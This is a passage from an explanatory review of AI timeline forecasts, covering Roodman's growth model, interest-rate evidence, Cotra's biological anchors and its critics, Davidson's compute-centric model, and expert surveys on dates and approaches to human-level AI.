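Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, looked for a trend in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series runs from 10,000 BCE, when perhaps four million people lived at subsistence level, to 2019. Over that period, the larger the economy became, the faster it tended to double.

In economic theory, growth can accelerate because any number of people can use the same idea, whereas one person's use of a field prevents somebody else from using it. Suppose an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output, and invests enough over a generation to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output is now four. Investment in the next generation can therefore be four times as large, adding four units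 of each input instead of one. Each input rises from two units to six and output rises from four to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation.

A curve of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman added random shocks to represent events such as the Black Death, fitted the model to the historical series and simulated 10,000 futures from 2019. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. He does not take infinity literally, since new ideas take time to spread. In one variant of the model, the boom exhausts natural resources and output collapses. But he thinks another economic explosion will come if the long-term pattern continues, and that AI is its most plausible cause. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* draws a less extreme forecast from the same model, an even chance that the world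 economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

The forecast is for an acceleration of growth from any cause, not necessarily AI, so it is more relevant to transformative AI than to HLMI.

A similar curve has already failed to predict world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to population data since the birth of Jesus, and it reached infinity in 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Roodman tested his own model by predicting each data point from only the earlier ones. Growth was much faster than the model predicted in the nineteenth century, and slower than it predicted after 1990.

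The likely reason is that people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. A comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* notes that the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model fit population estimates going back as far as a million years until this change. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) notes that income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, and thinks the same change helps to explain why. Growth had sped up while more output led to more people, and so to more ideas, but smaller families ended that feedback loop.

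Machines that could do people's work might restore the feedback loop, because an economy can use its output to build more machines, as it once used food to support more people. But the acceleration would then depend on the machines arriving first. Roodman's date of 2047 comes from a curve in which the loop never broke, so it can't be used to predict when such machines will arrive.

### What interest rates imply

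Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term bond prices should reveal whether investors expect transformative AI, because bond buyers have money at stake in the distant future. They consider two outcomes. In one, AI serves human values and raises world economic growth above 30% a year. In the other, AI does not serve human values and causes human extinction. Expecting either is a reason to save less now, because an extra dollar in twenty years is worth little to people who expect to be very rich by then and nothing to people who expect to be dead. Fewer people would then be willing to lend and more would want to borrow, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise.

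In the simplest textbook model, the real rate is roughly

r = ρ + δ + γg,

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and g is the growth rate of consumption. Take ρ = 1%, δ = 0 and γ = 1. Growth of 2% then gives a real rate of 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 30% halfway through the life of a 30-year bond, average growth would be 16% and the bond would have to pay about 17% a year.

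Some economists had doubted that expected growth raises interest rates in practice, so Chow and colleagues looked for evidence. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Those observations overlap and show only a correlation, but the researchers also found the link when they used forecasters' inflation expectations from 89 countries, and when they examined changes in growth prospects caused by new patents.

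When Chow and colleagues first set out the argument online, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that period or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. Interest rates alone cannot settle which is right, and the argument does not produce a year by which transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving.

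Low interest rates are also better evidence against near-certainty that transformative AI will arrive soon than against a modest chance of it. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that extinction and limitless abundance affect bonds in the same way, because people would have no use for savings in either case. Under the paper's equation, a 50% chance of either outcome within 30 years would add about 2.3 percentage points to the yearly return on a 30-year bond. A 10% chance would add only about 0.35 points, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of government debt or central-bank policy.

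Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, disputes the theory on the grounds that economic growth can take different forms. If some of it comes as new goods, for instance, people might save to buy them. People who fear extinction might also keep saving, since their savings will matter if they survive. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), by contrast, gives a reason for rates to rise even more. In its model, automation shifts workers' income to the people who control AI systems, and a household's share of that control depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. The resulting competition for wealth pushes one-year rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. If the model is right, low rates are stronger evidence that investors do not expect transformative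 AI soon.

The hardest step is using interest rates to forecast human-level AI. An investor might expect machines to match people at every task by the 2040s, but also expect companies to adopt them so slowly that economic growth never comes near 30%. She would then have no reason to demand a high return on a bond, so its price would not reflect her forecast of HLMI.

Andrews and Farboodi also averaged the change in US Treasury yields around 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points and were still lower 15 trading days after the release. They should have risen if investors thought each release brought explosive growth or extinction closer. In a simplified version of the economic model, the fall implies that after the average release investors lowered their estimate of the yearly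 chance of abundance or extinction by about 0.13 percentage points, expected less growth, or did some of both.

Fifteen events in two years is a small sample, though, and other news could explain the fall. Three of the releases on Andrews and Farboodi's list came between 3 November and 6 December 2023, when yields were dropping steeply because investors hoped for lower inflation and cuts in official interest rates. The result for long-term bonds is statistically significant only if we assume that release dates are effectively random.

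### How much the other evidence has to add

Davidson offers his 8% as a starting point that people should adjust for whatever else they know. A larger adjustment needs stronger evidence. A forecaster who moves from 8% to 50% is claiming that her evidence is about 11 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as it is if AGI won't. To reach 90%, that ratio would have to be about 100. Rapid gains in measured ability might be evidence that strong, but she has to show that they are. The base rate also constrains confident sceptics. On the calendar-year version, someone who gave AGI less than a 1% chance of arriving between 2020 and 2036 would need to have thought in 1956 that it would probably take some 1,500 years.

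There is no good test of whether 8% was a sensible starting point. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate any method against. Davidson suggested applying his framework to the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century, then checking how many arrived, but he left that for future work. The calendar-year version of his framework counts each year without AGI as another failure, so until AGI arrives, its probability for a fixed date such as 2036 can only fall, however capable AI systems become.

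## Forecasts that start from the brain or from a training method

A forecaster who assumes a particular route to human-level AI can estimate what it requires and how close researchers are to having it, which Davidson's base rates leave out. If the route is to train a neural network, for example, the requirement is a certain amount of training compute. Suppose a route needs R units of computing power, people can afford S units today, and the affordable amount doubles every d years. The wait is then

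d × log₂(R/S) years.

If a way of building human-level AI needs a thousand times the computing power available today, and the supply doubles every two years, it is about 20 years away. If it needs ten times more than that, the wait grows by less than seven years. If the requirement stays at a thousand times but the supply doubles every year, the wait falls to about 10 years. A large error in the requirement can therefore change the forecast less than a smaller error in the growth rate.

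### Matching the brain's speed

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, because he knew from building robots how much computing vision takes. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Extending the trend in computer prices, he concluded that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had used a lower estimate of 10¹³ and expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030.

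In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing power from its connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this by about 2020. His figure is 200 times Moravec's later one, but if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the higher figure delays the date by only about 11 years.

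Both men were roughly right about hardware. Supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations a second in the early 2000s, and a gaming graphics card released in 2022 at about $1,600 performs roughly 8 × 10¹³. But human-level AI did not arrive by 2010. Moravec had argued that progress in AI follows the speed of the computers available to researchers, and blamed the field's slow progress before 1990 on slow machines. However, researchers also need to know what program to run on a fast enough computer. Kurzweil allowed for this by dating human-level AI to 2029, about a decade after the hardware, and expected much of the missing knowledge to come from studying the brain.

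### Copying a particular brain

Whole brain emulation is a route that would need much less understanding of intelligence. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model of its parts and run the model. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out what this would take in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). They distinguished eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum effects, and for most of them estimated the computing power needed and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it. Four of the levels show the spread:

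| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | Firing of neurons and strength of connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical activity in the parts of each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| Single molecules | Random behaviour of individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

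Most participants at a 2007 workshop thought one of the first three levels would be enough. That leaves 25 years between the earliest and latest dates, even for forecasters who agree on the route.

These dates cover only the computing. Games companies, banks and AI developers all pay for faster chips, so computing power gets cheaper whether or not anybody wants to emulate a brain. There is no comparable market for microscopes that can image a whole human brain. To trace the brain's connections, a microscope would have to distinguish blocks of tissue about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. A 1.4-litre brain contains about 10²¹ such blocks, so a microscope that recorded a billion a second would take about 35,000 years. Many microscopes could share the work, but forecasters have no long-run price trend from which to predict when somebody will build and pay for them.

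Researchers also have to turn a scan into a working model. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. They could not work out from the wiring alone how strongly each neuron affects the others, and when the roadmap appeared more than twenty years later, nobody had a faithful emulation of the worm. A forecaster who relied on computing power would have expected one much earlier.

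### Training a network on the brain's budget

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, combined the brain comparison with a different route, training one very large neural network. Her *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) forecasts when a project will be able to afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model". Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains this term as a single model that would count as transformative AI once many copies of it were running. Cotra released her report as a draft and warned in the accompanying note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that its numbers were "very much in flux".

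Cotra took her figure for the brain from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, who had concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second were probably enough to match it. She assumed that a transformative model would be somewhat less efficient and need about 10¹⁶. The harder problem was to say how much computation had gone into "training" the brain, because the answer depends on what counts as training. She used six answers, which she called anchors:

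- **Lifetime.** Training is what a brain does between birth and the age of 32. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, that comes to about 10²⁴. Cotra raised it to 10²⁸, partly because engineers' products are usually less efficient than nature's. A lower figure would also have implied a good chance that AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played the video game StarCraft II, should already have been transformative.
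- **Neural network, with a short, medium or long horizon.** The model runs at about the brain's speed and has as many adjustable numbers (parameters) as is usual for a network of that speed. The three versions differ in how long it takes to find out whether a change to the model has helped.
- **Genome.** The model runs at about the brain's speed but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Its training resembles evolution, so feedback is slow.
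- **Evolution.** Training is all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each computing on average about as much as a nematode worm.

| Anchor | Typical requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network | 10³² (short horizon), 3 × 10³⁴ (medium), 10³⁷ (long) | 65%, of which medium has 30% |
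| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | no figure | 10% |

The horizon is measured in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. The horizon is short for a language model that predicts the next word, because each prediction can be checked almost at once. When a model is learning to run a research project, feedback might take months. Cotra's short horizon runs from one to 1,000 subjective seconds, the medium from 1,000 to a million (about 12 days) and the long from a million to a billion (about 32 years). She called the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

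### From one anchor to a date

For a neural-network anchor, the requirement is the product of three numbers: operations per subjective second, subjective seconds per data point (the horizon), and data points. Cotra estimated the last from experiments on how the need for data grows with the size of a network, and arrived at about 22 trillion. The middle of the medium horizon, on a scale of multiples, is about 30,000 subjective seconds. This gives

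10¹⁶ × 30,000 × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10³³.

Cotra combined whole ranges instead of single middle values, and her typical figure was higher, at 3 × 10³⁴.

Three trends then bring the date closer. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and that this would double every 2.5 years. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that the sum would double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the largest economy. And she assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit. For the medium-horizon anchor, the halving time was two years and the limit was a thousandfold reduction. If the largest economy grows by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020, the sums are as follows:

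| Year | Largest training budget | Operations per dollar | Affordable operations | Required operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10³² |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2044 | $430 billion | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

The budget first covers the typical requirement for one anchor, the medium-horizon one, in 2044. To get a probability for a given year, Cotra worked out what share of each anchor's range was affordable by then, multiplied that share by the anchor's weight, and added up the results. In 2044 about half of the medium-horizon range is affordable, so this anchor contributes about half of its 30% weight, or 15 percentage points.

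Overall, the model gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The median moved to 2090 with inputs she considered conservative and to 2040 with inputs she considered aggressive, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, and the probability by 2036 ranged from 2% to 45%.

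### "2020 algorithms" and the soft upper bound

The figure of 3 × 10³⁴ operations is what training would take with the architectures and training methods of 2020. Although Cotra did not expect anybody to train a model that way in 2044, she used 2020 methods as a fixed unit, much as economists quote old prices in today's money. She counted later inventions as reductions in the requirement. This works well for inventions that reduce the computation needed for a task that was already possible, but badly for those that make an impossible task possible, because there is no earlier requirement to reduce. Cotra recognised this second kind of progress, which she called a breakthrough, but the steady halving in her model describes only the first kind.

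Training one giant model is also an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI. Somebody may find a cheaper way first, so the date when brute force becomes affordable can serve as an upper bound on the arrival date. The bound is soft because a company that can afford the computation might still lack the data or fail its safety tests. Cotra therefore thought her model's probability was too high for the very near future and too low for dates such as 2075, by which time people would probably have found "an entirely different path" (quoted by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute). For the 10 to 50 years in between, she could not tell which error was larger, so she used the output as her rough estimate of when transformative AI would arrive by any route.

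Sceptics who think the other anchors are too optimistic can still use the evolution anchor as an upper bound on the computation needed, arguing that evolution did produce human intelligence. But *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines* objects that the anchor counts only the computation done in nervous systems. Anyone repeating evolution in a computer would also have to simulate an environment, which could take far more computation than simulating the animals' nervous systems.

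The choice of target has little effect on the date in these forecasts. Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same anchors for somewhat different definitions of transformative AI. Karnofsky applied her results to another target, AI that can automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, and in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* he called hers the forecast he found most informative. A comparison with the brain gives no obvious way to estimate how much less computation an easier target would need, so people give the same date for several events.

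### The argument with Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected forecasting AI from biology in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. In his view, the amount a machine needs depends on what its designers know, and forecasters cannot use biology to predict when the designers will gain that knowledge. One of his examples of a failed forecast was Moravec's predicted date of 2010.

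Yudkowsky tests the idea of a steady halving against AlphaGo, the 2016 program that beat a champion at Go. If better algorithms halve the required computation every two and a half to three years, researchers in 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo with only 8 to 16 times its computing power. He challenged his readers to explain how. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to work out how to train networks with many layers, and they could not have learned this just by having a bigger computer. The example is a good argument against projecting a halving rate across a period in which the basic method changed. It is a weaker argument if researchers in 2020 already had a basic method that could reach human-level AI, which Cotra's model mostly assumes.

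He also invoked Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasts always put powerful AI thirty years away. Cotra's forecast of 2050 fit this rule exactly. But she has since moved her date earlier, contrary to it, and older predictions support the rule only weakly.

Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the critique addressed assumptions the report does not make. Cotra had not claimed that transformative AI would come from scaling up 2020 methods, or that her estimates of computation determined the date. This is a fairer defence of the calculation than of its use in forecasting. If the report only bounds one route to transformative AI, a reader who expects new methods should pick a date earlier than 2050, which was Yudkowsky's view.

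A reader's review posted below Cotra's draft offered a different defence, comparing the framework with climate models and arguing that it assumes very little because users can put in their own beliefs. Someone who thinks data is the real obstacle, for instance, can raise the requirement and slow its decline. This flexibility also means that users can get almost any date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, recalls changing each number in Cotra's spreadsheet to the one he believed and getting a median of around 2030. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put in the views of superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-term questions, who had taken part in a 2022 tournament. With Cotra's requirement and the superforecasters' estimates of prices and spending, the model gave about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100.

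The superforecasters evidently did not accept the conclusion their own inputs implied. With those inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2070. When the organisers asked superforecasters directly for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year of economic growth above 15%, the median answer was 3.8%. Some of that gap exists because a model could be affordable before it affects the economy. The rest probably reflects doubt that this much computation would be enough.

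### How Cotra changed her mind

By August 2022 Cotra had moved the year by which she thought transformative AI was 50% likely from 2050 to about 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% two years earlier) and 60% by 2050. The increase for 2036 implies that what she learned in those two years was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

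The most important reason she listed was a change in the event she was forecasting. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, particularly scientific research. She now thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. Part of the ten-year shift therefore comes from a less demanding definition of the event rather than from faster expected progress.

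The lower bar also changed her view of the training horizon. She had thought that a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that teaching it this would take long-horizon training. Writing and testing code gives much quicker feedback, so she put more weight on short horizons and added an anchor for simply scaling up language models to around the size of the brain.

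She also reasoned that useful AI products would attract more investment in chips and algorithms, and that AI systems might do some of the research themselves. Deep learning had kept progressing, on several benchmarks faster than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. In the worked example above, that correction alone moves the date from 2044 to 2040.

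Some evidence suggested later dates, including how few useful products companies had built from language models. Cotra also worried that her own biases could affect her forecast in either direction. She might update too slowly because admitting a large error could cost her credibility, or she might favor early dates because most of her friends already expected AI soon and hardly anybody had told her that her dates were too early.

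Cotra has since joined METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, and now bases her short-range forecasts on measurements of those systems rather than on the brain. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering in 2026 already looked much too conservative. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that a company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by only 25%. She thought this was much more likely within three to five years, but for the first time she could find no solid trend showing that it would not happen soon.

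### A requirement from scaling laws

The Direct Approach (2023), by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu at Epoch AI, estimates the training compute needed for human-level AI from scaling laws rather than from the brain. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a language model's training compute to its errors in predicting text. Some error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The rest, ε, measures how much the model's writing differs from human writing.

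Imagine a perfect judge who reads a passage and has to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. Each token (a word or part of one) gives the judge ε units of evidence on average, so being 90% sure takes about

ln(9)/ε tokens.

With ε = 0.01 this is about 220 tokens, or a long paragraph. A better model has a smaller ε, so the judge needs more text to recognize its output. Barnett and Besiroglu reason that if a model can go unrecognized for the length of a scientific paper, it should be able to do the thinking that goes into one. Under a scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, making ε ten times smaller takes about three million times as much training compute.

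They treat the result as an upper bound, because a model could be an excellent scientist and still write in a way that identifies it as a model, and because human judges are much less perceptive than a perfect judge. With its default settings, the interactive version of the forecasting model put the year when the probability reaches 50% in the early 2030s. The bound depends on the scaling law holding far beyond the sizes tested so far. It also depends on text being enough, and a convincing paper about an experiment is not much use if nobody can carry out the experiment.

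### Adding AI's own contribution to research

Cotra's 2020 model assumes that computing prices and algorithms improve along fixed trends, regardless of what AI can do by then. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) replaces this part of the model. Unlike Davidson's base rates, the new model depends on how AI works. In it, as training runs grow, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, including tasks in chip design and AI research. This speeds up progress in both fields, which makes the next training run more powerful, and the cycle repeats until AI can do every cognitive task.

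Davidson's best guess for that last stage was 10³⁶ operations with 2022 algorithms, more than Cotra's medium-horizon anchor requires. The feedback still brought the date forward. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective published on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts Davidson's median at 2043, compared with 2053 for the earlier model.

### Forecast inputs and measured trends

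The same retrospective, from February 2026, compares the inputs of both models with what happened. It relies on a 2025 report by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation. They left out the growing length of training runs, which added somewhat to the total. Their main error was on algorithmic progress. They expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI estimated that it tripled each year.

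Cotra and Davidson expected "effective compute", the product of all the trends, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Crox put actual growth at 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, effective compute grew as much in five years as Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow in more than nine.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's 2020 study of six image-recognition systems. It found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on improving a benchmark score, but nobody can yet measure progress towards a transformative model in the same way. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the study's use of a task that had become easy. Later research found much faster gains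 on harder tasks.

Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress matters as much as the rate of progress. In the worked example, if algorithms improved threefold each year, they would reach the thousandfold limit by 2027. The computation required would then stop falling, and the date would still be 2044. Without the limit, the date would be 2033. Faster progress therefore brings the date forward only if algorithms can improve more than Cotra assumed.

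The anchors themselves had much less effect. Astral Codex Ten reports that the estimates barely change if we keep only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model as too confident because it used ranges for the requirement but single fixed values for trends such as algorithmic efficiency. Its probability of less than 10% before 2030 depended on those values being right.

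When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, its median date moved from 2043 to 2030. Sarma and colleagues find that models based on compute now centre on the 2030s. They say that independent researchers in climate modelling already challenge models' assumptions and compare predictions with outcomes, and want the same for compute-based AI forecasts.

Astral Codex Ten takes the new date as a sign that the method was sound and only an input was wrong. The change of paradigm that Yudkowsky expected had not come by February 2026, and AI had improved largely through more computation, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would arrive before 2050 either because deep learning worked sooner than Cotra thought or because something else replaced it, and the retrospective judges that reasoning basically right. The rerun is a weaker test of the method than it seems, because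 Crox corrected the growth rates, which people can measure, but kept Davidson's guess of 10³⁶ operations, which nobody can check until somebody builds such a system. Many people in the field now expect a date similar to the rerun's 2030, but their agreement is weak support because they have seen the same trends.

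## Surveys that asked about dates and approaches

Cotra and Davidson each assumed a route to human-level AI and calculated a date from it. Other researchers have asked experts for dates without assuming a route, and some have also asked which methods would contribute. Almost every survey between 1972 and 2019 defined human-level AI differently.

### Early polls

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. He asked how many years it would take to achieve "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". The results were 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. Müller and Bostrom reprint these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Michie asked for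 a single estimate, so his poll doesn't show the years by which respondents saw a 10% or 90% chance of success. He gave no response rate.

At AI@50, the 2006 Dartmouth anniversary conference, the organisers held a vote on the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Only 23 of the 123 voters chose a date within 50 years. Fifty chose a later date and 50 chose "never", so the median answer was after 2056. The phrase "every other aspect" seems to have made the question very demanding. On a separate question, 44 of 89 voters thought that within 50 years people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought.

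Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, got much earlier dates from 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. The participants filled in the survey on paper and under their own names, and the response rate is unknown. Baum and colleagues asked about several milestones, with these median answers:

| Milestone | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
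|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a school exam for nine-year-olds | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Pass a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Do Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

The same people answered all three questions, so the 15-year spread in the 50% years comes from the choice of milestone. But they disagreed about the order of the milestones. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test would have to hide its superior abilities. Another said a machine might pass the school exam through advances in language processing without being as intelligent as a child. They agreed only that no other milestone would come after superhuman AI, the fourth on the list.

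Baum and colleagues then asked for dates assuming that AGI research received an extra $100 billion a year. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the answers changed by only a few years, although a typo led some participants to read $1 billion instead. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary of the results, reports that many participants thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers. Several expected so much money to slow the field down by drawing scholars into fundraising and administration.

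The participants also chose among technical approaches, including neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded store of knowledge. Most preferred a design that combined several of them. Probability theory had the most support of the individual techniques, but no single one had more than a few strong backers.

Progress since then has come largely from one of those techniques, neural networks, and from spending far more on computation. The participants therefore seem to have been wrong about both the technique and the funding, though they may have been right about funding in 2009, when nobody had yet shown that spending more on large neural networks would produce much better results.

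*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports an informal poll from a conference in January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. They asked when there would be a machine that could "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%.

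They also asked how closely the first such machine would resemble the human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 expected something extremely close to biology, such as a brain emulation, 12 expected a machine substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected a completely artificial one. That is too few answers to distinguish the result statistically from an even split. They then asked for a milestone that would indicate human-level AI was within five years. Eight of the 24 answers mentioned emulating a brain, usually an animal's, and none mentioned training a program on large amounts of text.

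### Müller and Bostrom's list of approaches

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire about HLMI, in their looser sense of the term, to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. The median answers differed by group:

| Group | Responses | Response rate | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
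| Two AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The well-known pooled date of 2040 is also the median answer of the AGI group, which supplied 42% of the responses. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. If each group counted equally, the average of the four medians would be 2047.

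Before asking about dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which "research approaches that might contribute the most to the development of such HLMI" respondents would pick from a list of 17 options. Respondents could tick as many as they liked. These were the ten most popular:

| Rank | Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| 2= | Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
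| 2= | Algorithms learned from neuroscience | 42.0% |
| 4 | Neural networks | 39.6% |
| 5 | Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| 6 | Large datasets | 35.5% |
| 7 | Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| 8 | Methods that nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| 9= | Brain emulation | 29.0% |
| 9= | Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |

An integrated cognitive architecture combines abilities such as memory, perception and planning in a single design. Logic-based systems, the main hope of the 1980s, got 21.3%. Robotics got 4.1%, and Bayesian nets, a standard way of using probability theory in AI, came last with 2.6%.

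Neural networks, very large datasets and much faster hardware, the main ingredients of the progress since 2012, took fourth to sixth place. More of Müller and Bostrom's respondents put their hopes in cognitive science and neuroscience, which have contributed much less to recent language models than that ranking would suggest. The ranking is more striking because a neural network had won the 2012 image-recognition contest shortly before the first group received the questionnaire. Nobody can fully score the list until HLMI exists, though, because the last steps might still need one of the other approaches.

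Brain emulation divided the groups more than any other approach. In the AGI group, 46% ticked it, while none of the 29 most-cited authors did. No one has emulated a human brain, so the most-cited authors' judgement looks better so far.

The ranking also depends on how Müller and Bostrom divided up the field. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one respondent wanted a box for machine learning in general instead of one for neural networks. Anyone who expected machines to learn from data but favoured no particular technique had no obvious box to tick. Müller and Bostrom attached little importance to the particular options, and included the question partly to make respondents think about what HLMI would involve before they estimated when it would arrive. Since everybody saw this question first, we can't tell whether it changed the dates.

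They also checked whether people who favoured a particular approach gave different dates, and found no relevant correlation. This is only weak evidence that views about method don't affect dates, because respondents ticked nearly five of the 17 options on average (the shares add up to 474%), and someone who ticks five approaches has not committed to one.

About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only 7 answered "never" when asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving. Most of the 30 must have skipped the question about dates or given a year for a machine that they thought no method would help to build. About a third of respondents expected an important contribution from methods that nobody had yet thought of, so their dates can't be estimates of how long a known method will take.

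### Who answers

Experts who think human-level AI is near have more reason to attend a conference about it and to fill in a questionnaire there. AI Impacts considers the AGI-09 participants "highly selected for being optimistic", and Sandberg and Bostrom describe their own respondents as self-selected. Two of the four groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed had attended conferences the pair organised, and those groups had the highest response rates.

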